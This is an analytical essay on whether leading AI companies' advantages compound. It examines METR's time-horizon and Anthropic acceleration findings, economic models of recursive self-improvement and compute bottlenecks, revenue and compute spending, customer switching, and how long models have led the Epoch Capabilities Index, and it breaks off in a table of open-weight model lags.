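METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours when the answers were easy to check. METR had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 on its original set of tasks.

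A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, and a 3.6-month doubling time multiplies it by about 10. If a follower is always six months behind, the leader's horizon is 1.8 times the follower's at the slower pace and 3.2 times at the faster pace.

However, the two figures come from different sets of tasks, and METR has noted that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. In the set it released in January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Human times for very long tasks are expensive to collect, but long tasks are the ones that distinguish the newest models from each other.

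Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check. The November update included some that need judgement, and the results were much less impressive. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next also requires judgement that nobody can check quickly, so a model that codes very well but chooses poor experiments would speed up only part of the research loop.

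Faster progress can also have causes other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures of capability, but reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering, seem to have driven the acceleration. The three measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies had been trying hardest to improve and where automatic checking makes training easier. If human researchers found a better training method, progress would speed up for a while even if φ were 0.

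### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR looked for the feedback more directly at Anthropic, where its staff worked for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

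Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but it called that judgement substantially uncertain and thought that other causes had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

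This is the best public evidence that the loop has become strong, and it surprised some specialists. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. It also notes that the acceleration is much easier to see when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump and no other change in pace.

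A doubled pace still doesn't establish that φ is above 1. Anthropic kept adding staff and compute throughout, and in the equation a growing *k* can produce acceleration even when φ is 0.9. To separate the two explanations, METR would have to know how fast Anthropic would have progressed with the same people and chips but with last year's models. The guess of 80 percent is an attempt to estimate this, but outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

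METR quotes Anthropic as saying that the purpose was to keep confidential details from speeding up other developers. Anthropic evidently thinks that rivals could speed up just by reading about its methods. It has good reason to know, so this is a small piece of evidence that spillover matters.

Whether a lead widens depends on Anthropic's pace relative to its rivals' pace. If Anthropic progressed twice as fast as an otherwise equal company, that company would fall another twelve months behind every year. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. The drop could mean that Anthropic is pulling away, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. There is no comparable study of OpenAI or Google, so outsiders can't tell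 whether they have sped up less than Anthropic, by the same amount or more.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He based this on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion. Even if he is right, doubling research output may not double progress, because the remaining discoveries may be harder and researchers may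 have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

### Do discoveries pay for the next ones?

Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists take up the first of these problems in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They define *A* as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a company can train an equally good model with half the compute, *A* has doubled. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if, with outside inputs held fixed, *A* grows at a higher percentage rate when *A* is higher. In their basic model, this happens only if a 1 percent rise in *A* speeds up discovery by more than 1 percent (φ > 1).

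The paper cites two studies of past progress in software and AI, by Erdil and colleagues (2024) and by Eth and Davidson (2025), and says that both estimate that this condition fails without additional feedback loops. Without such a loop, a research team of fixed size would see its percentage gains shrink. The frontier companies have instead kept hiring people and buying chips.

AI researchers could supply the missing loop. To see how, it helps to split φ into two parts, as Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, do with slightly different symbols. Let *q* be the effect of existing discoveries on the next ones, so that a *q* below 1 means that further percentage gains get harder. Let λ (lambda) be the payoff from extra research effort. It is at most 1, because researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way or repeat each other's work.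 Now suppose that AI systems can do everything a human researcher does. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many of these systems on the same chips. Research effort then grows in step with *A*, and if nothing else runs short,

φ = *q* + λ.

If *q* is 0.4 and λ is 0.5, for example, then φ is 0.9 and percentage growth fades. If λ is 0.7 instead, φ is 1.1 and growth speeds up by itself. A fairly small error in *q* or λ can therefore reverse the conclusion. Whitfill and Wu interpret Erdil and colleagues' estimates as allowing a sum above 1, but they describe the evidence as imperfect and mixed. So the historical studies rule out a runaway loop only for research in which AI systems don't replace or add to the researchers.

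Research in 2026 clarified the question but did not settle it. In their METR note, Cunningham and Whitfill write that the most uncertain relationship is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. The whole loop depends on this link. They estimate their model's parameters but call the calibration "very loose". They list several things that could make an acceleration fade, including shortages of data and compute, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also say that the companies could publish more of the relevant data.

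### Whether scarce compute holds back the loop

AI research needs people, or AI systems, to think of ideas, and it needs compute to test them. Suppose a company had ten times as many researchers but the same number of chips. The researchers might still make much faster progress by planning more carefully and running smaller experiments, or most of them might be stuck waiting for compute.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and many AI researchers can make up for scarce chips. If it is below 1, compute and researchers are complements, so compute limits research effort and φ falls back to *q* alone. Whitfill and Wu point out that a runaway loop would then require *q* to be above 1. But if *q* were above 1, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without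 AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

One study used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. Over those years, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the companies responded by using much more compute per employee, the two inputs are probably substitutes. A first model based on this idea gave an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that limited compute would not stop the loop of AI improving AI.

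Their second model counts experiments near the size of the best current models instead of raw compute. Each such experiment needs more chips as those models get bigger. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity near zero would make researchers and large experiments almost perfect complements, so extra AI researchers would add next to nothing without more compute.

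Neither estimate is solid. The data contain only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most of the companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate is also less stable than the paper suggests. When they calculated compute prices another way, the elasticity fell to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, although the elasticity is now below 1 instead of above it.

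The data also miss the period that matters most, because they end in 2024, before AI systems did much of the research. Lorica reports that METR's more recent work at Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That counts somewhat against the more pessimistic estimate, since researchers who were already waiting for chips could hardly have doubled the pace. But Anthropic was continually adding compute, so the finding can't show what would happen if its supply stopped growing. Mowshowitz notes that the company redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

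Under both answers, compute affects how the companies rank. If large experiments are essential, the company with the most chips can run the most of them. If AI researchers can replace experiments, they still need chips to run on. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers equals *A* times the compute available for running them, divided by the compute each one uses. Two companies with equally good models but different amounts of compute would then have different numbers of AI researchers, which would change the lag between them.

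### What happens when companies learn from each other

The equation for two isolated companies leaves out the exchange of ideas, staff and tools between them. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds a model that includes it. He starts with one organisation and asks whether a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. His answer is a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the number that epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

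*R* = χ*a*/σ.

Here *a* is how much better AI raises the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that remains after checking, training and release, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements grow from one cycle to the next when *R* is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. For a single company, *R* > 1 corresponds to φ > 1 in the simpler equation.

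A company that doubles its staff and compute may progress much faster without changing *R*, and a company whose *R* has just passed 1 may look ordinary for some time. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop, which is a good reason to be cautious about both of METR's results. He also expects a self-amplifying phase to be temporary within any one approach to AI, because the difficulty of new discoveries eventually grows faster than AI's ability to help. A capability gap that opened during such a phase would then tend to close, because the leader would slow down first.

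When there are several companies, an improvement at one can also raise productivity at the others. Burtsev shows that the group can therefore be self-amplifying even if no company would be by itself. Suppose there are two companies, and each unit of improvement at one leads to 0.8 units there in the next cycle and 0.4 units at its rival. Neither would be self-amplifying alone, because 0.8 is less than 1. But if both are one unit ahead of where they would otherwise have been, each gets 0.8 units from its own work and 0.4 from its rival's, or 1.2 in total, and the industry accelerates.

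With the same numbers, a lead shrinks. If only one company has the extra unit, it has 0.8 in the next cycle and its rival has 0.4, so its lead falls from 1 to 0.4, then to 0.16 a cycle later. An industry can therefore have a powerful research loop even though leads keep disappearing. A speedup in AI research everywhere is very weak evidence about whether the leading company will stay ahead.

Burtsev compares three invented industries. In the first, closed laboratories share little and gradually diverge, because he starts one of them with a stronger internal loop than the rest. In the second, three companies with weaker loops share a lot. Although they put in 20 percent less effort, they get from human-level AI to far superhuman AI in about 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 for the closed laboratories. In the third, rival blocs put in more effort but pass on advances slowly and unevenly. This industry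 reaches human-level AI first, after about nine years, then takes about another four and a half to reach far superhuman AI.

These figures are not forecasts. Burtsev chose the baseline timing to fit surveys of experts, and he writes that the strength of the feedback, the rate at which progress gets harder and the speed at which the loop closes are "not presently constrained by direct empirical estimates". In his model of a single organisation, the step from human-level to far superhuman AI takes 72 years without feedback and less than six months with the strongest feedback he tried. He also chose the amounts of transfer between companies for illustration. Those amounts are the model's most important numbers for a lead, and the best available clue to their size is how long followers have taken to catch up.

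## Whether money, chips and customers make a lead grow

A company that keeps putting more into research than its rivals will eventually get further ahead of them, however strong the research loop is. The commercial question is whether the lead itself brings in the extra money, chips and customers. In *An update on AI's most important number*, Epoch AI researchers You and Bye (2026) describe the main mechanism as a "compute feedback loop", in which better AI earns revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute makes better AI.

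The loop has clearly worked for the industry as a whole. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. But Anthropic, which started behind, grew faster. It went from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion at the end of July, while OpenAI took a year to go from $13 billion to a little over $40 billion. Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter, according to 智东西's *曝OpenAI拿下超6.7亿年单！打“骨折”、送额度、配工程师，就为了抢Anthropic客户* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. If the loop mainly rewarded the company with the most revenue, OpenAI's lead should have grown.

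### How revenue turns into compute

Anthropic's accounts are the best public record of the loop. The company disclosed them in its S-1, the prospectus American companies file before selling shares to the public. The table uses figures from *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. The compute costs for the first two quarters are calculated from Sacra's totals and ratios.

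| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.40 |
| Second | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.08 |
| Third | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.72 |

Anthropic's revenue rose by 47 percent in the third quarter, while its compute costs rose by about 78 percent. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic mainly blamed compute bought under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long contracts. It spent $5 billion on this short-term compute, about half its compute bill for the quarter.

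The loop is therefore weakest when a company succeeds faster than it planned. Chips are scarce, and *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still not meet demand. A company with a sudden rush of customers has to pay the highest prices for extra capacity, while a rival that reserved chips two years earlier may get more of them from a smaller budget. Serving the new customers also uses up compute. Anthropic's figure covers both running models for customers and developing new ones, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase went into research.

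Some of the money also ends up with competitors. Google has invested in Anthropic and supplies much of its compute, and the amended prospectus lists a hosting commitment with Google of at least $121.3 billion. OpenAI's audited statement for 2025, which became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, is summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, nearly half of which went to Microsoft. By July 2026, Microsoft was reportedly replacing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own to save money (Wheatley, 2026, *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models*).

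Google has no comparable figure because its parent company, Alphabet, does not report Gemini's revenue separately. Alphabet took in more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. It can keep buying chips for Google DeepMind even in a year when Gemini loses customers, so Google's compute hardly depends on its AI revenue. The simple loop leaves out this kind of income from other businesses, which protects a company that is behind.

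Competition also limits how much revenue a better model earns. Anthropic estimated that lower prices and contractual discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or roughly 3.5 percent of third-quarter revenue. Patience (2026) argues in *Edition 15* that open-weight models can hold down everyone's prices without winning much of the market, because buyers can threaten to use them. His example is Meta, which released a frontier model in October and three days later gave away another that he thinks will be good enough for many of the same buyers.

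### A follower that grows faster

Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023, less than it now spends in a week.

Suppose the leader begins by spending ρ times as much as the follower, and that each year the follower's spending multiplies by *f* and the leader's by *l*. The two draw level after

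*t* = ln ρ / ln(*f*/*l*) years.

If the follower starts at half the leader's spending, and the growth rates are 4 and 3, then *t* = ln 2 / ln(4/3), or about 2.4 years. The starting ratio of one half is only an example. The real ratio was probably closer to one by late 2026, since Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year and OpenAI had committed about $50 billion for 2026. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic's figure is a quarterly rate and OpenAI's is an annual commitment. If the follower starts at 80 percent of the leader's spending, *t* is about nine months.

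The result is sensitive to small changes in the growth rates. If the follower's rate is 3.5 instead of 4, the time it takes to catch up in the first example rises from 2.4 years to 4.5. Real companies also couldn't sustain these rates for very long. If the follower started at $20 billion a year and the leader at $40 billion, both would be spending about $560 billion a year by the time the follower caught up.

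Frontier companies can keep up such growth for a while by taking chips from other users, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* found that others probably use most AI compute. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production. Once all the companies slow to the same growth rate, the one ahead at that point would keep its proportional lead, but it may not be the company that led at the start.

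### What the extra compute buys

Even a large advantage in compute may give a much smaller advantage in research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Labour here includes work by AI systems. If two companies have equal labour, the one with twice the research compute progresses only 2^0.45 ≈ 1.37 times as fast. By the lag formula in the previous section, its rival would fall about four and a half months further behind each year. The advantage would be larger if the company with more compute also used its chips to run more AI researchers.

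With the same exponent, a company that earns 10 percent more than an otherwise equal rival and uses the money to buy 10 percent more research compute would progress about 4.4 percent faster. Its revenue lead would grow only if that faster progress brought in more than 10 percent extra revenue. This could happen if customers readily switch to whichever model is slightly better, but such customers would leave just as quickly when a rival released something better.

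Greenblatt's exponents are modelling assumptions, so these numbers are only a guide. Tadepalli applies the model to METR's guess that AI caused 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration. He argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to buy more research compute for them, and that AI's share falls below half once the extra compute is counted separately. If he is right, money mattered more to Anthropic's acceleration than METR's estimate implies. But he infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentive to buy it, and the company has not published how much compute its researchers used.

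### Whether users' data keeps a leader ahead

Companies can also learn from their customers. People type requests, correct mistakes and abandon answers that don't help, and a company can train its next model on records of this. A company with more users would have more of this data, and if that made its model better, the model would attract still more users.

The customers who pay the most contribute the least training data, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms exclude training on commercial customers' data by default. More data also brings diminishing returns. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., DeepMind, 2022) found that the part of a model's error that more training text can remove shrinks in proportion to *D*^−0.28, where *D* is the amount of text, so doubling the text removes less than a fifth of that error. The result is for ordinary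 text, but records of coding agents at work could be more useful per word.

Sacra puts ChatGPT's audience at more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, against about 40 million customers of all kinds for Anthropic. Yet by late November the two companies' best public models had almost the same ECI score, so the number of users alone does not decide model quality. Usage data may still matter in narrower fields. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, two months before OpenAI's first version of Codex, and its business then grew fastest in coding. An early start on coding data could have contributed to this, but so could a better product.

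### The theory of lock-in

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, is the classic account of how a small early lead can become permanent. In Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology also becomes more useful as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns to adoption.

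Take an adopter who prefers B. To this person, A is worth *a* + *s*·*n*_A and B is worth *b* + *s*·*n*_B, where *b* is greater than *a*, *n*_A and *n*_B are the numbers of earlier adopters, and *s* is the benefit from each of them. The adopter chooses A anyway once

*n*_A − *n*_B > (*b* − *a*)/*s*.

If the natural preference for B is worth 10 and each earlier adopter adds 0.5, the tipping point is a lead of 20 adopters. After that, people of both types choose A, so its lead grows with every arrival. Arthur proved that one technology must eventually take the whole market. Nobody can predict which from the technologies alone, and the winner may be the worse one. Without increasing returns (*s* = 0), the market stays divided.

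This is very close to what people in AI mean when they say that early leads compound, but Arthur assumed that adopters choose only once and that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices strategically. A business that buys AI can choose again next month, and the trailing company can offer it a discount, which raises *b*. Each new model also changes *a* and *b*.

It is also unclear how large *s* is for AI. A telephone is useless unless other people have one, whereas Claude works about equally well for a law firm whether or not other law firms use it. Each customer builds up habits, stored instructions and connections to other software. These make it harder for that customer to switch, but they don't give new customers a reason to choose the same product.

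Economists also dispute how often lock-in to a bad technology happens. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which Paul David (1985) described as an inferior layout that survived because typists had already learned it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout was poor, partly because Dvorak himself had been involved in the tests. They argued that when an alternative is much better, somebody can usually profit by helping customers switch.

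### What happened to earlier pioneers

Early marketing studies found a large first-mover advantage. William Robinson and Claes Fornell (1985) reported that, in consumer goods markets, pioneers had an average market share of about 29 percent, compared with 17 percent for early followers and 13 percent for late entrants. Their data came from businesses that still existed, and managers decided whether their own businesses had been pioneers.

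Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis thought both features made pioneers look more successful than they were. For *Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (1993), they used accounts written when the markets were new to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They found that 47 percent of pioneers had failed and that the average pioneer's market share was 10 percent. In many categories people had forgotten the real pioneer. Chux disposable nappies, for instance, were on sale decades before Pampers, which is widely remembered as the first.

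Golder and Tellis also looked at early market leaders, the brands that led once a category began to grow quickly. These entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, and only 8 percent of them failed. The comparison is partly circular, since a brand counts as an early leader only if it has already beaten its rivals. Even so, it makes the study harder to use as evidence against the belief that early leads compound. OpenAI did not make the first chatbot, but it led when the market began to grow quickly, so it looks more like an early leader than a pioneer.

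Later work was more favorable to pioneers. Robinson and Sungwook Min (2002) compared 167 pioneers of industrial goods with 267 early followers and found that the pioneers were more likely to survive. Min, Manohar Kalwani and Robinson (2006) separated markets by how new the product was. Pioneers did well when the product was a modest improvement on something familiar, but were more likely to fail when it was really new, because they had to learn what customers wanted through expensive trial and error. Frontier AI is closer to a really new product. However, all of these studies measure sales and survival, and none covers a product that helps design its own successor.

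### How easily customers leave

The idea that AI companies can lock in their customers has some support. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, said that Anthropic still needs to work its way so deeply into its customers' operations that leaving becomes almost impossible. The Pentagon may have been close to that point in February 2026. During its dispute with Anthropic over military uses, it regarded Claude as the best model available and expected replacing it to be costly and disruptive, according to Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026).

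Ordinary businesses have switched between AI providers more freely. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). OpenAI's head start with businesses had lasted about three years. Ramp sees only firms that use its services, and customer counts don't measure spending, but the change is consistent with the revenue figures.

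By autumn some customers were shifting work from Anthropic to OpenAI. The Information's *Anthropic's Margin is OpenAI's Opportunity* tracked several hundred engineers at Rippling, a maker of human resources software. In May, Anthropic's models did 57 percent of their coding work and OpenAI's did 16 percent. By late October OpenAI's share had risen to 52 percent, and 智东西 puts Anthropic's at 18 percent.

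Replit, a platform for building software with AI, moved most of its AI spending from Anthropic to OpenAI. The shift began in August, when OpenAI cut the price of its small Luna model by 80 percent and Replit adopted the model for a free service (Forlini, 2026, *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'*). According to 智东西's summary, Replit had intended to stay with Anthropic, but Anthropic would renew its discount only if Replit promised to spend more. OpenAI offered more than 30 percent off and won a contract worth over $100 million a year. Replit changed its code in a few hours and adjusted its product in a few days, less time than it had spent negotiating with Anthropic.

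The discount that wins over a customer is a rough measure of lock-in. Replit left Claude for a discount of somewhat more than 30 percent, so its switching costs and any preference for Claude's quality were together worth less to it than the discount. Replit can also switch more easily than most customers because choosing between models is part of its business. A bank that has retrained thousands of employees would find it harder. Yet OpenAI offered one bank twice as many ChatGPT accounts for the same annual fee when the bank began to consider a trial of Claude.

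Reporters seek out customers who switch, not those who stay, so these cases cannot show how common switching is. Replit's contract equals about 0.1 percent of Anthropic's run rate, which Sacra estimates reached $80 billion by the end of October. Sacra also puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at roughly 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. But a customer can spend nine times as much on Claude while spending even more on a rival, and Sacra notes that companies often use both suppliers and move work between them when a new model comes out.

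The contracts themselves bind few customers for long. Usage-based payments made up 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so customers could cut their spending without cancelling anything. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, less than it took in during the previous quarter. Anthropic was still taking a hard line on discounts in September, according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*. By November it was offering large ones of its own, according to The Information's *Anthropic Is Pushing New Products, and Big Discounts*. The change suggests that Anthropic thought its customers could leave.

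An AI company can also lose customers by expanding into their markets. Spellbook, which sells AI for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

### Investors and the fall in AI shares

Success attracts investment, which can come years before profits. Anthropic's private valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May, when it raised $65 billion in one round. At the higher valuation, the company could raise far more money by selling the same fraction of its shares.

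Investors also fund companies that are trying to catch up. Anthropic raised billions while it trailed OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) later put Anthropic in first place but warned that the lead "could be fleeting", partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own expansion. Investors don't always favour the biggest spender, either. In the spring, Axios reported that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares.

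Companies use this capital to take on spending commitments that remain due even if investors lose enthusiasm. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic also intends to set up its own data centres. By the time of the amended prospectus in November, its purchase commitments and leases of all kinds came to about $895 billion. About $70 billion of that falls due in the year from October 2026, and an average of more than $100 billion a year falls due after that until the end of 2030.

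Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its share sale. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, worries more about the following years. He points out that Anthropic needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup its commitments and could struggle to pay if demand for Claude Code is nearly saturated.

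AI shares then fell sharply in early November. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), listed financing and the returns on AI spending among investors' worries. Lenders had also become more demanding. Patience wrote in October that rising interest rates were hurting CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to buy chips that it rents to AI companies.

Despite the fall, Anthropic was able to sell its shares to the public that same month, but the loop's outside funding became more expensive. A company worth $1.5 trillion can raise $50 billion by selling about 3 percent of itself, but if its value halves, it has to sell nearly 7 percent. If suppliers such as CoreWeave also pay more to borrow, they will try to pass the cost on. Because the commitments are fixed, a company that ordered chips for growth that doesn't happen still has to pay for them, so the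 loop can also shrink a lead.

A shortage of capital would hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic if OpenAI's costs still exceed its revenue by close to the 2025 margin. A company with cash could buy capacity that its rivals had to give up, so a downturn could enlarge a lead. Google would be in the strongest position, whether its models were ahead or behind, because advertising pays for its chips.

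## How long leads have lasted and how rivals catch up

If a company's lead compounds, rivals should find it increasingly hard to overtake that company. Comparing the models released since 2023 shows whether this has happened, at least among public models. Most analyses of these models rely on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### How the index turns test scores into months

Because benchmarks soon become too easy, two models released two years apart may have no test in common that tells them apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical method that Epoch AI uses to get round this. They give each model *m* a capability *C*ₘ. Each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D*_b and a slope α_b, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

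score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(*C*ₘ − *D*_b))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4.5's capability at 2.09 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, GPT-4.5 would score about 54 percent and GPT-5 about 79 percent. If the difficulty were 0, they would score 98.5 and 99.5 percent, so the benchmark would hardly separate them.

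A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results at once. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same one. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and old scores shift a little whenever new results come in.

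A single score doesn't show which tasks a model is relatively good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A company can therefore lead in the work its customers pay for and still trail on the index.

There are two ways to convert a difference in scores into months. The simpler one is to divide it by the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 of their original units a year, and that the top ten models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other. Dividing 0.2 by 0.55 gives a little over four months. The other way is to count the months since any model first reached the follower's current score. This doesn't assume a steady pace, which is an advantage because Epoch AI found that scores began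 to rise faster at about the time reasoning models appeared.

### How long each leader stayed ahead

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. According to Epoch AI, 17 models led between then and the end of June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest of these leads, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported this as the lead having "changed hands 17 times". But Epoch AI's count includes times when a company's new model overtook its own previous one. When o1 took first place in December 2024, it replaced o1-mini, another OpenAI model, which had led for 96 days. OpenAI therefore led for 194 days in a row. It began another run in June 2025 with o3-pro, followed by GPT-5 and then GPT-5 Pro. Going by Epoch AI's scores and release dates, no rival passed OpenAI until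 Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, 161 days after the run began.

Some of the 17 changes were also too small to mean much. GPT-5 Pro took the lead with a score of 150.48 against 150.00 for GPT-5, but the confidence interval around its score is about ten points wide. Epoch AI says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

Even when leads are counted by company, they don't appear to compound. These three OpenAI runs lasted 352, 194 and 161 days, each shorter than the last. Three runs are too few to establish a trend, and by 2025 more companies could afford to train a frontier model. OpenAI also kept regaining first place, which gives some support to the view that leaders have an edge, though an edge can last without growing.

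The rankings were still changing in autumn 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 23 October that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. Less than three weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. By the end of November, OpenAI's best public model scored about the same.

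### How far behind the followers are

Analysts have measured the lag more carefully for two overlapping groups of followers, open-weight models and Chinese models, than for the companies that trade first place. Epoch AI has published several estimates, including Barry's estimate for hacking skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run their own tests. The most recent general estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

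| Follower | What the test covers | Period | Lag | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | General (ECI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | General (ECI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight models | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
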